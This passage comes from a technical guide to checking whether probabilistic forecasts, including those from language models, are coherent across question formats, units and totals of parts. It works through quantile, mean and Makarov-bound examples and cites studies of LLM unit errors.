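Engelberg and colleagues concluded that agencies should ask for probabilities instead of point predictions, but Clements disagrees. He had earlier found that the point predictions had smaller squared errors than the centres of the histograms. In 2012 he looked at how each forecaster revised both answers during the year. New data should count for more as the end of the year gets closer, because there is less time left for anything to change. A model of learning with this property explained the point predictions well but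 not the histogram means. The histograms were also poorly calibrated, although Clements allows that this may be partly due to the methods economists use to fit a smooth curve to a few bins.

### Stated, sampled and internal distributions

With a language model, the manager can also get a distribution from its repeated answers or its internal states. To check the stated distribution against repeated answers, the manager could collect 100 samples and count how many fall in the stated 90% interval. If the two agree, the count will be about 90, with a standard deviation of 3, so chance is very unlikely to produce a count as low as 75. If the model states a full distribution, the manager can find the largest gap between F(x) and the share of samples at or below x. When the two agree, this gap will be below about 14 percentage points 95% of the time with 100 samples. With ten samples the threshold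 rises to about 41 points, so the check can detect only large disagreements.

The meaning of the samples depends on the request. If the manager asks "what will sales be?" and the model answers 100 every time, that doesn't contradict an interval of 82 to 128, because the manager asked for a best guess. Comparing the samples with the interval tests coherence only if the manager asks for a random draw from the model's forecast, and even then a mismatch may only mean that the model is bad at drawing at random. The spread of the samples also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

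A model's internal states contain a good deal of information about the answers it will give, so reading them seems to offer a way to avoid sampling. Piskorz and colleagues trained networks called probes to predict the distribution of Llama-2-7B's sampled answers from its internal states, before it had written a digit. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's average squared error for the mean of 100 samples was 0.006, against 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. The probes also tracked how widely the samples spread. But a probe trained to match samples doesn't give independent evidence of any underlying forecast the model has, and when its predictions differ from the samples, the first explanation to consider is an error in the probe.

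The format in which a model is asked for a probability can also change its answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, either as a single number or as five candidate numbers with weights. In all 15 combinations of model and set-up tested, which included versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, asking for five candidates reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. In 14 of the 15, the answer moved most in response to new evidence when it was taken to be the candidate with the largest weight, less when it was the weighted average, and least when the weights were ignored. These were yes/no items about everyday scenes, so the effects may differ in size for sales or prices.

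A stated distribution can also be highly repeatable without agreeing with anything else. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models spread probability over 300 US airports as travel destinations, up to 20 times per prompt. Each model's most probable destinations stabilised quickly, but Llama models of different sizes differed by more than changes to the traveller or the season could explain. Huang and colleagues ruled out repeated sampling and internal probabilities as infeasible at their scale, so they couldn't check whether the stated distributions matched either. Neither they, nor Jhang, nor Piskorz and colleagues compared stated quantiles with samples for the same real-world quantity, which is the comparison the manager would most want.

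### Which answer is the forecast

If the model's 75% quantile is 109 but it gives a 40% chance of exceeding 109, the manager still has to decide which answer to believe. A track record on similar questions would help, but studies of people have not consistently favoured one format. People seem to do better at judging intervals than at producing them, which favours asking for probabilities. Clements's professional forecasters, however, did better with a single number than with a histogram. Jhang cites work on opinion surveys by Meister and colleagues (2025), in which the distributions that language models stated in words were closer to the real populations than those read from their internal probabilities, but this may not hold for forecasts.

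Averaging the answers to different wordings is easy, but anyone who sees only the average can't tell how much the wording mattered. Grace and colleagues did not know which of their two wordings was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. This produced the widely quoted date of 2047, 24 years after the survey. The half of respondents who saw one wording had pointed to 17 years, and the half who saw the other had pointed to 34.

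There may also be no single forecast behind the answers. The students who knew nothing about the Jakarta index gave a number for every bin, but changing the bins changed the numbers completely, and better questions would not have revealed a belief. The Decision Analysis Society's members, by contrast, seem to have had fairly stable beliefs that were distorted in a predictable way. A tester can find out which group a language model resembles by varying the format several times. If one distribution plus a simple bias, such as the pull toward equal shares, accounts for all the answers, it makes sense to treat that distribution as the model's forecast. If nothing simple accounts for them, the spread of answers describes what the model knows better than any single answer does.

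For a decision, I would not let the manager choose after seeing the answers, since that invites picking the convenient one.

The manager should choose the question format in advance, based on the decision. If the second warehouse pays off only when sales exceed $109 million, the manager should ask for the probability that they will, treat it as the forecast, and use the quantile to check it. If the lease is worth signing at any probability above 30%, then answers of 25% and 40% lead to opposite decisions, and the manager needs better evidence before relying on either.

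## Unit conversion and other changes of scale

A forecast should not depend on the unit in the question. A tester can ask a model for next year's sales in dollars in one session and in euros in another, or for the level in one and the growth rate in the other, then convert one answer and compare the two. But quantiles, means and standard deviations convert by different rules, and a tester who uses the wrong rule will find violations in a coherent forecast.

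### How each summary converts

Quantiles are the easiest to convert. Let q be the quantile of X at level p, and let h be any continuous transformation that always increases, such as taking a logarithm. Then

h(X) ≤ h(q) exactly when X ≤ q,

so P(h(X) ≤ h(q)) = P(X ≤ q) = p,

which makes h(q) the quantile of h(X) at level p. If h decreases, then h(X) ≤ h(q) exactly when X ≥ q. For a continuous quantity this has probability 1 − p, so h(q) is the quantile at level 1 − p. Suppose a forecaster gives a new car's fuel economy a 5% quantile of 25 miles per gallon and a 95% quantile of 40. In gallons per 100 miles, 25 becomes 4 and 40 becomes 2.5, so 2.5 is now the 5% quantile and 4 the 95% quantile. A tester who forgets to swap the levels will think that the quantiles cross.

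| Summary of X | Linear change, a + bX | Curved change, h(X) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile q at level p | a + bq; the level becomes 1 − p if b is negative | h(q); the level becomes 1 − p if h decreases |
| Mean μ | a + bμ | No exact rule |
| Standard deviation σ | σ times the absolute value of b | No exact rule |
| Density f(x) | f(x) divided by the absolute value of b | f(x) divided by the absolute slope of h at x |
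| Probability of a bin | Unchanged, with converted edges | Unchanged, with converted edges |

Adding the constant a doesn't change the standard deviation, which is easy to overlook when converting temperatures. A forecast with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 5°C has a mean of 68°F and a standard deviation of 9°F. Adding 32 to the standard deviation, as one does for the mean, would wrongly give 41°F.

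A density is probability per unit, so it must change with the size of the unit. The sales forecast from the warehouse example puts 25% of its probability between $100 million and $109 million, an average of 2.8% per million dollars, or 0.0028% per thousand dollars. The divisor in the table's density row is called the Jacobian factor.

The quantile rule can fail when a transformation jumps or reverses direction. Suppose the firm pays a royalty of 10% of its sales, or 8% if they exceed $100 million. Median sales of $100 million would bring a royalty of $10 million, but that is not the median royalty, because the royalty is at most $10 million for all sales up to $125 million, a range to which the forecast gives a probability of between 75% and 95%. Above $125 million, any level of sales brings a larger royalty than every lower level. Hanbali and Linders (2025) prove in *Monotone tail functions*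 that the rule still holds for quantiles in such a region. The 95% quantile of sales, $128 million, therefore converts correctly to a 95% quantile of $10.24 million for the royalty.

Medians calculated from samples can also fail to convert exactly. In an example from *Quantiles Equivariance* (Hosseini, 2010), one student finds the median of ten earthquakes on the Richter scale and another finds their median shaking amplitude. With an even number of values, each student averages the middle two. The Richter median converts to an amplitude of 178,692, but the second student gets 179,352, because averaging two logarithms is different from averaging two amplitudes. A tester can avoid this by sampling an odd number of answers from the model.

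### Why means need more care

Suppose a forecaster gives a car equal chances of 20 and 40 miles per gallon, for a mean of 30. Over 100 miles the car will use either 5 gallons or 2.5, so its mean use is 3.75 gallons. Dividing 100 by the mean economy gives only 3.33 gallons. A forecaster that reports means of 30 and 3.33 while expressing any uncertainty about the car's economy is therefore incoherent. Someone buying fuel for 100 such cars, each driving 10,000 miles, should expect to need 37,500 gallons, but the wrong conversion gives 33,333.

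The tester can still check the two means against each other, because each limits the other. The curve 100/x bends upward, so by Jensen's inequality the mean use cannot be lower than 100 divided by the mean economy. If the economy must lie between 20 and 40 miles per gallon, there is also an upper limit, because the curve between those points lies below the straight line joining its ends. At 30 miles per gallon, that line is at 3.75 gallons. If the mean economy is 30, the mean use must therefore be between 3.33 and 3.75 gallons. A mean use of 3.2 gallons would fail for any distribution, while 4 gallons would fail only because of the assumed range.

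### Logarithms, growth rates and exchange rates

Forecasters often work with the logarithm of a price or a count and convert the result back. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's methods, explains that quantiles and medians can be converted back directly but means cannot, and that a symmetric interval becomes asymmetric. Suppose the logarithm of a price follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the median price is 100. The 90% interval is symmetric in logarithms but runs from 44 to 228 in price. The mean price is 113, but converting the mean logarithm back gives 100.

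The peak of the distribution moves too. The most probable logarithm corresponds to a price of 100, but the price density is highest at 78, because the Jacobian factor varies with price. Asking for a "most likely value" on both scales is therefore a poor way to check coherence. The ratio of the 90% interval's width to the 50% interval's also changes, from 2.4 in logarithms to 2.7 in price, so a tester who uses such ratios to look for odd shapes should compare forecasts on one scale only.

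If this year's level is known, growth over a single year is a linear function of next year's level, so even the means must agree. Growth over several years compounds. Suppose sales of $100 million are equally likely to fall by 10% every year for ten years or to rise by 20% every year for ten years. They will end at either $35 million or $619 million, with a mean of $327 million. The mean growth rate is 5% a year, but ten years of 5% growth would give only $163 million. A model that answers "5%" and "$327 million" is coherent, but a tester who compounds the mean rate will wrongly fail it.

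People's forecasts differ with the unit even when the conversion is linear. *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* (Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, 2019) reports three studies that varied in participants' expertise, the information they had and how they were paid. In all three, people who forecast returns had higher expectations than people who forecast prices. Showing them charts of returns instead of prices lowered their expectations. A tester can run the same comparison on a language model by stating today's price and asking for next year's price in one session and the return in another.

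Coherent mean forecasts of an exchange rate and its inverse need not be reciprocals. Suppose a dollar is equally likely to buy 0.80 or 1.25 euros a year from now, which gives a mean of 1.025 euros per dollar. A euro will then buy either 1.25 or 0.80 dollars, so the mean is also 1.025 dollars per euro. The two means are coherent because they come from the same distribution, even though they make each currency seem to be worth more than the other on average. A tester who expected the second mean to be 1 divided by the first, or 0.976, would record a false violation.

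### Conversions that are really new questions

Converting next year's dollar sales into euros at next year's exchange rate adds a second uncertain quantity. Suppose sales are equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million, and a dollar is equally likely to be worth 0.80 or 1.00 euros. If the two are independent, mean sales are €90 million. If high sales always coincide with a weak dollar, the mean is €88 million, and if they always coincide with a strong one, it is €92 million. All three means are consistent with the same separate forecasts of sales and the exchange rate. The conversion is only a change of unit if the question fixes the rate, as in "sales in euros at 0.90 euros per dollar, whatever the actual rate turns out to be".

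Adjusting for inflation raises the same problem. Converting sales from next year's prices to this year's requires an inflation rate that nobody knows yet. If the model's 95% quantile is $128 million in next year's prices and its median for inflation is 3%, the tester cannot require a 95% quantile of $124.3 million in this year's prices. Very high sales figures may be more likely in years of high inflation, which would make the quantile in this year's prices lower.

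A change of definition can look like a change of unit. "Annual sales" may refer to the calendar year or the financial year, and "cases" may mean confirmed cases or all infections. No conversion factor connects such figures. When Andrews and Sarkar asked models about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, they specified in the prompt that they meant the return on a single day after the anniversary, not the cumulative return over the intervening years. They also told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed. Without these instructions, a model could have given sensible answers to a different question.

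### How language models handle units

The experiments on language models and units test calculation or recall rather than forecasting, so every question has a right answer. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) started with 3,600 arithmetic problems with exact answers and restated many of them using fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units, which gave 8,600 prompts in all. Five systems with downloadable weights, two of them the same model compressed to different degrees, answered the prompts.

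When the problem gave lengths or volumes in a smaller unit but still asked for the answer in the original one, four of the five systems got at least 97% right. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% correct to 69.9%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated a total of 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres. Nearly all of these errors came from two of the four types of problem. The model still answered 98% and 93.5% correctly on the other two types, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how often it would make such errors elsewhere.

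Most of the failures on the problems in scientific notation came from the software that read the answers. It accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, although the prompt had not ruled out either form, and the systems scored between 0.5% and 34.7%. When Atta-Duncan allowed for the second form, they scored between 88.6% and 99.6%, and some of the remaining failures were replies that had reached the length limit. A tester who finds that a model fails mostly in one notation should read some of the failed replies before attributing the failures to the model. A check that tests only the form of an answer can also accept a wrong one, such as "3,630 metres".

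In a further experiment, Atta-Duncan tried to use disagreement between notations to find wrong answers. Each system answered three versions of 120 problems. The versions differed either in notation and units or only in wording. The three answers disagreed 122 times when the notation and units varied and 15 times when only the wording varied. But in 121 of the 122 cases, the answer chosen from the three was right. The systems made very few mistakes on these problems, so there were few wrong answers to find. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every disagreement between units as a sign of a bad forecast.

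Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven small and medium-sized models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two quantities were close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one over the other. Two simpler facts, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. The model seems to have combined these two rough cues instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

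This could affect forecasts with thresholds. If a model has learned about a river's floods in metres and the question asks for the probability of a level above 480 centimetres, the large number could lower the model's answer even though its expectations about the river are the same. Sasaki and colleagues tested only short answers to direct comparisons and note that models that reason at length may behave differently.

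Recall also depends on the unit. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven models for facts such as a country's GDP per person, food prices and the distances between cities. When the models could choose the currency for GDP, they used US dollars 80% of the time. Bui and colleagues scored each model at 100 minus its average percentage error, capping each error at 100%. The largest models averaged 75 in dollars but about 21 in other currencies, a fall of 72%, even though the scoring used whichever of the year's monthly exchange rates suited the model best. When these models explained their working first, the loss disappeared, although the longer replies added about 300% to the cost. The smaller models still lost 44%.

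Explaining their working had also helped earlier models. In *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT got 48% of English unit problems right when it answered directly and 77% when told to think step by step. Forgetting conversion ratios was probably not its main difficulty, although Xu and colleagues thought that models had trouble remembering them. When the prompt already included worked examples, adding the ratios lowered ChatGPT's score from 80% to 76%.

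All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their error rates don't show how often a current model will make mistakes. The kinds of error they made are more useful to a tester. They are reasons to look for errors of exact powers of ten, to let the model reason before it answers, and to ask in the unit that its sources are likely to use. Unlike these tasks, a forecast has no known right answer. If a model gives two figures that don't match, it may have converted wrongly, or the choice of unit may have changed the forecast itself.

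### Running a unit check

The tester should first ask the same question in the same unit several times, since answers that vary within one unit will also vary between units. The first comparison between units should use a linear conversion with a fixed factor, such as millions and thousands of dollars, because every summary must then agree after conversion. A reciprocal pair, such as sales per employee and employees per million dollars of sales, tests whether the model swaps the quantile levels. A level and a growth rate make a good third pair if the question states the base figure. The units should be ones that the system's users will use, since a failure in Chinese li matters little to a firm that measures in miles.

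The check also needs an allowance for rounding. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research which found that people say 50 when they mean 47 and that listeners take round numbers as approximate. Suppose the model's median for the warehouse space the firm will need is 50,000 square feet in one session and 5,000 square metres in another. The first answer converts to 4,645 square metres. But if the model rounded it to the nearest 10,000 square feet, the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 4,181 to 5,110 square metres. If the model rounded the second answer to the nearest 1,000 square metres, that figure could be anywhere from 4,500 to 5,500. The ranges overlap, so there is no violation. A second answer of 5,200 square metres, apparently rounded to the nearest 100, would be a violation because its range starts at 5,150. The tester can make the check stricter by asking for three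 significant figures, which keeps the rounding error in each answer to 0.5% or less.

Asking for several quantiles in each unit helps to tell a slip from a changed belief. The table shows the sales forecast in euros at a fixed rate of 0.90 euros per dollar, followed by two invented sets of answers that fail the check.

| Quantile level | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
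| Correct conversion, € million | 73.8 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 115.2 |
| Model A's answers | 91.1 | 103.3 | 111.1 | 121.1 | 142.2 |
| Model A ÷ correct | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Model B's answers | 75 | 88 | 97 | 108 | 130 |
| Model B ÷ correct | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

Model A's forecasts are too high by a factor of 1.23 at every level, which is the error that results from dividing by 0.90 instead of multiplying. Model B's ratios rise steadily and match no conversion factor, so it seems to have given a different and more optimistic forecast. Repeated runs add evidence because a scaling error that happens only some of the time produces two separate clusters of answers, such as one around 90 and another around 900, while a change in the underlying forecast shifts the whole spread of answers.

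A constant ratio alone doesn't prove a conversion error, since a model could forecast uniformly 23% higher sales. The tester can check by asking the model, in a new session, only to convert the dollar figures. If it makes the same mistake, the error is in the arithmetic. If it converts them correctly every time, the unit in the original question probably changed the forecast.

Some forecasting systems remove suspected slips automatically. The system in *LEAP* (2026) uses language models to update a starting estimate based on data, and it drops any answer more than four standard deviations from that estimate as a likely unit mismatch, outdated memory or mix-up between assets. For a starting estimate of 100 tons with a standard deviation of 12, it would drop anything below 52 or above 148. This catches a tenfold error but misses a confusion between metric tons and US tons, which changes the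 figure by only about 10%. Such a filter also removes the model's failures before a coherence test can detect them, so the tester should record the raw answers first.

The manager can avoid further conversion errors by always asking for the forecast in dollars and converting it to euros in a spreadsheet. If the unit changes the forecast itself, this won't fix the problem, because the spreadsheet will only convert whichever forecast the dollar question produced.

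## Totals and their parts

The manager can also add up the model's forecasts for North and South in a spreadsheet and compare the total with the forecast for the whole firm. The means must add up, but the 95% quantiles need not, as the warehouse example showed.

Suppose a model forecasts next year's demand for a product in each of two cities. Each forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100,000 units and a standard deviation of 10,000. In a new session, the tester asks the model about the two cities' combined demand.

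### What has to add up

The mean of the total must be 200. This holds for any distributions and any relationship between the cities, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A stated mean of 210 would violate this by 10.

Standard deviations have to satisfy a looser rule. If ρ is the correlation between the parts (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they move together), the total's standard deviation σ satisfies

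σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting ρ to −1 and then to 1 shows that σ must lie between the difference of the two standard deviations and their sum. For the two cities, σ can be anything from 0 to 20. The check is stricter when the parts are unequal. If their standard deviations were 10 and 4, σ would have to lie between 6 and 14.

The correct 95% quantile for the total depends on how demand in the two cities is related. Each city's 95% quantile is 116.4, and the unrounded figures sum to 232.9. The table shows the correct 95% quantile for the total if the two demands are jointly normal.

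| Relationship between the cities | Standard deviation of the total | 95% quantile of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always move in opposite directions (ρ = −1) | 0 | 200.0 |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 14.1 | 223.3 |
| Partly move together (ρ = 0.5) | 17.3 | 228.5 |
| Always move together (ρ = 1) | 20 | 232.9 |

If the parts are independent and normally distributed, a tester can instead check that the squared distances between quantile and mean add up. For example, if a given quantile is 16.4 from the mean for each of two parts, it should be about 23.3 from the mean for the total. Han, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2021) use this rule to train a forecasting system in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series*. A tester should not require it of a forecaster who thinks the parts are correlated.

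Medians can fail to add up too, if the distributions are skewed. Suppose two cities each have an independent 40% chance of ordering 100 units and otherwise order nothing. Each city's median is 0, but the chance that neither city orders is only 36%, so the median of the total is 100.

If the parts cannot be negative, every quantile of the total must be at least as large as the same quantile of each part, as with cumulative and new deaths. This rule is most useful when one part dominates. If a firm makes nearly all its sales in one region, a model could easily give a higher 95% quantile for the region's sales than for the firm's total sales.

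### How far a quantile of the total can move

If the tester knows only the forecast for each city, the 95% quantile of the total can be anywhere from about 198.7 to 239.2. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked how to find such limits. According to Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Makarov and Rüschendorf solved the problem independently in 1982, and the limits are now usually named after Makarov.

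If combined demand is above 239.2, at least one city must be above half of that, 119.6. Each city has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 119.6, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. Combined demand therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 239.2, so 239.2 is the upper limit for its 95% quantile.

The lower limit works the same way. If combined demand is at most 198.7, demand in at least one city must be at or below half of that, about 99.4. Each city has a 47.5% chance of demand that low, so the chance that combined demand is at most 198.7 can be no more than the sum of the two, 95%.

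Splitting the total in half isn't always best. For parts with distributions F and G, the general limits on the probability that the total is at most z are

max over x of [F(x) + G(z − x) − 1] ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ min over x of [F(x) + G(z − x)],

with 0 replacing a negative lower limit and 1 replacing an upper limit above 1. Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*, works these out for normal distributions. When both parts have standard deviation σ and their means sum to μ, an even split is best. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the lower limit is 2Φ((z − μ)/2σ) − 1 for z above μ, and the upper limit is 2Φ((z − μ)/2σ) for z below μ. Setting each equal to 0.95 gives

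z = 200 + 20 × 1.960 = 239.2 and z = 200 − 20 × 0.063 = 198.7.

A tester can apply the same idea to stated quantiles without a formula for the distribution. The total's 95% quantile can be no higher than the sum of the two parts' 97.5% quantiles, or the sum of one part's 98% quantile and the other's 97% quantile, because in each case the chances of exceeding the two quantiles add up to 5%. For a lower limit, the two levels must add up to 95%. Using 95% for one part and 0% for the other gives the first part's 95% quantile plus the second part's minimum. If that minimum is zero, the limit is the first part's 95% quantile, which is the rule for parts that cannot be negative.

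The upper limit, 239.2, is higher than the 232.9 that results when the cities always move together. The 95% quantile is the lowest of the top 5% of outcomes for the total. When the cities move together, these outcomes start at 232.9 and run far higher, because each city's most extreme years coincide. Suppose instead that both cities have their top 5% of outcomes at the same time but in reverse order, so that the highest demand in one city comes with demand of only 116.4 in the other. This evens out the totals and raises the lowest of them to 239.2, which occurs when both cities are at 119.6. If the pattern covers slightly more than 5% of outcomes, the total's 95% quantile is just below 239.2.

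Few forecasters would believe in such a pattern, so an answer of 236 for the two cities is coherent but suspicious. With rare events, however, the total's quantile can exceed the sum of the parts' quantiles for ordinary reasons. Hu and Kang give an example with two independent events that each have a 4% probability, such as two factories that may have to close next month. The 95% quantile of closures is zero for each factory. The chance of at least one closure is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of the total is one. In finance, a quantile of losses is called value at risk, and *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* describes this behaviour as one of the main criticisms of the measure.

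### When quantiles do add up

Quantiles add up when the parts are comonotonic, meaning they all rise and fall with a single common factor. Each part then reaches its 95% quantile in the same outcome, and so does the total. Hu and Kang show that, for continuous distributions, this is the only case in which quantiles add up at every level. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (Imamura and Kato, 2025) proves that comonotonicity is necessary even for the weaker requirement that the total's quantile never exceed the sum of the parts' quantiles. With independent cities, for example, the total's 95% quantile is below the sum of the cities' 95% quantiles, but its 5% quantile is 176.7, above the sum of 167.1. Adding the ends of the two 90% intervals gives a range 65.8 wide, while the correct interval for the total is 46.5 wide.

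For normal forecasts, Hu and Kang calculate the gap exactly. It is the normal quantile, 1.645, times the difference found by taking the sum of the parts' standard deviations minus the total's standard deviation. For independent cities, that is 1.645 × (20 − 14.1), or 9.6.

When a total has many parts, the sum of their upper quantiles can far exceed the same quantile of the total. Hu and Kang forecast overnight trips in 76 Australian regions, one quarter ahead, at 28 different dates. At each date they added up the regions' 95% quantiles. The sum was about 3.2 million trips higher than the 95% quantile of the national total, calculated from the same joint distribution. The median gap was 160% of the width of the national 90% interval.

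If a publisher forces all the quantiles to add up, at least one of them must be wrong unless the parts are comonotonic. The sum of quantiles can still be useful. If every region stocks up to its own 80% quantile of demand, the sum is the firm's total stock, even though it isn't the 80% quantile of total demand. A question such as "how much stock will the firm need?" could mean either number, so the tester should specify which.

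*Coherence is not enough* shows that numbers can add up and still make a poor plan. In one example, two stores have mean demands of 40 and 60, and management sets the total at 85. Six defensible ways of dividing the total give the first store from 27.5 to 51.1. All six pass an additivity check, but the worst stocking plan has an expected cost 61% higher than the best.

### Making the test stronger

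With limits of 198.7 and 239.2, the quantile check will catch only gross errors. The tester can narrow the range by asking how the parts are related. If the model gives a correlation of 0.3, the total's standard deviation must be 16.1, and an answer of 12 is a violation. A model may find it easier to forecast the difference between the cities' demands than a correlation. Whatever the correlation, the variances (squared standard deviations) must satisfy

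variance of the total + variance of the difference = 2σ₁² + 2σ₂².

The right side is 400 here. Standard deviations of 17 for both the total and the difference would make the left side 578, so at least one of the four answers would have to be wrong.

Knowing the correlation still doesn't determine the quantile of the total. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1% chance of default, with correlations below 0.1. The highest possible 99.9% quantile of total defaults is 50 times the figure that applies if a once-in-a-thousand-years event has not yet occurred. Correlation can be low on average even when there is a small chance that almost everyone defaults together.

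The tester can get more information by asking for joint scenarios, say 100 possible versions of next year, each with a figure for both cities. The tester adds up each pair and compares the distribution of the sums with the model's forecast for the total from a separate session. The model must supply the pairs, because if the tester has only separate samples for each city, the result depends on how they are paired. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (Zhang, Li and Kang, 2023) describes several ways of combining such samples. Pairing them in order of size assumes that the parts are highly correlated, while shuffling them assumes that the correlation is weak. For the two cities, the total's 95% quantile would be about 232.9 with sorted pairs and about 223.3 with shuffled pairs.

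The tester can also ask for the average of the highest 5% of outcomes, known as expected shortfall in finance, where the outcomes are losses. It is 120.6 for each city. However the cities are related, the expected shortfall of the total can't exceed the sum of the two cities' values, which is 241.3. In the 5% of outcomes where combined demand is highest, a city's average demand can't be higher than its average in its own top 5%, and adding the two cities gives the rule. An answer of 245 would therefore certainly fail. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* warns that the rule can fail for distributions with jumps if the tester averages everything beyond the quantile. For counts, the tester should average over exactly 5% of the probability, including only part of the probability at the cutoff value if necessary.

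Expected shortfall also helps when the tester has several quantiles of the total. Zhang and Richardson distinguish limits that are attainable at a single point from limits that one joint distribution attains everywhere. Answers can therefore pass one at a time and still fail together. Suppose the model gives combined demand a 5% quantile of 201 and a 95% quantile of 239. Each is within its own limits, which for the 5% quantile are 160.8 and 201.3. By the same argument as before, the lowest 5% of totals must average at least 158.7. The mean must then be at least

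0.05 × 158.7 + 0.90 × 201 + 0.05 × 239 = 200.8,

which contradicts the required mean of 200.

Using many parts can reveal a different kind of error, in how the model combines the parts' uncertainties. Suppose the model forecasts mean sales of 100 for each month, with a standard deviation of 10. The yearly mean must be 1,200. The yearly standard deviation is 10 × √12, or 34.6, if the months are independent, and 120 if they are perfectly correlated. If the average correlation between months is ρ, the yearly variance is 1,200 × (1 + 11ρ), so the tester can work out the correlation implied by the model's monthly and yearly forecasts.

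| Yearly standard deviation | As a share of the yearly mean | Implied average correlation between months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34.6 | 2.9% | 0 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.18 |
| 90 | 7.5% | 0.52 |
| 120 | 10% | 1 |
| More than 120 | More than 10% | None possible |

If a model forecasts sales with a margin of 10% for each month and 10% for the year, the margins imply that the monthly errors are perfectly correlated, so January's sales would be enough to calculate the year's total exactly. The model more likely attached the same percentage to both, in which case at least one of the margins is wrong.

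However, adding more parts does not tighten the strict limits on quantiles. The yearly 95% quantile is 1,257 if the months are independent normals and 1,397 if they are comonotonic, but coherence alone allows it to be almost as high as the sum of the months' expected shortfalls, 1,448. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) shows that the highest possible quantile gets relatively closer to that sum as the number of identical parts grows.

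### Two definitions of coherence for totals

Statisticians who forecast hierarchies, such as products within stores within regions, use the word "coherent" in two ways. Zhang, Li and Kang call forecasts coherent if the distribution of each total equals the distribution of the sum of its parts. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the joint distribution of the total and its parts to give positive probability only to combinations that add up. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) states the same requirement in terms of samples, each of which must add up.

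The requirement on combinations is stricter. Software might draw demand for two independent cities and then draw the total separately, from a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 14.1. The total has the same distribution as the sum of the parts, so it meets the definition based on equal distributions. But one scenario could have demand of 90 and 95 in the cities and a total of 210, when the cities add up to 185. Using these scenarios to plan deliveries and warehouse space together would give meaningless results. If every combination adds up, the total automatically has the same distribution as the sum of the parts.

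Both definitions assume that the forecaster has specified how the parts are related. A tester who has only separate forecasts for each part and the total can check only whether some joint distribution that meets the stricter definition would produce them all. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu, 2022) gives an example in which each half of a year has a count of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The separate forecast for the year gives 50% to a total of 0, 20% to a total of 1 and 30% to a total of 2. Its mean is 0.8, but the halves require a mean of 1, so no relationship between the halves can make these forecasts coherent. A yearly forecast of 40%, 20% and 40% would have the right mean, and the forecasts would be coherent provided that the two halves have the same count 80% of the time.

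A program that assumed independence would reject that second forecast as well, since independent halves give 25%, 50% and 25%. Some forecasting methods do make this assumption. For instance, *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) calculates the distribution of a total from independent parts before adjusting its mean. The assumption is reasonable for making a forecast, but a tester who adopts it will label coherent forecasts as contradictory.

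### Averages, shares and ratios

An average over a fixed number of parts is a total divided by a constant, so the same rules apply after division. The tester has to know whether the quantity is the total or the average of its parts. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) notes that quantities such as sales add up over time, whereas the price of a day's electricity is the average of the hourly prices.

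Shares of a total must add up to 100% in every outcome, so their means must too, but their medians and other quantiles need not. Ratios are harder to check because the denominator may also be uncertain. Hu and Kang use two equally likely scenarios for a region's labour market. In one, 10 of 100 workers are unemployed, and in the other, 40 of 200. The mean unemployment rate is 15%, but the mean number of unemployed divided by the mean number of workers is 25/150, or 16.7%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the unemployment rate is higher in the scenario with more workers. They must agree only if the number of workers is known in advance. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) presents what it describes as the first methods for adjusting whole distributions to fit such relationships.

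### Do language models' parts add up to their totals?

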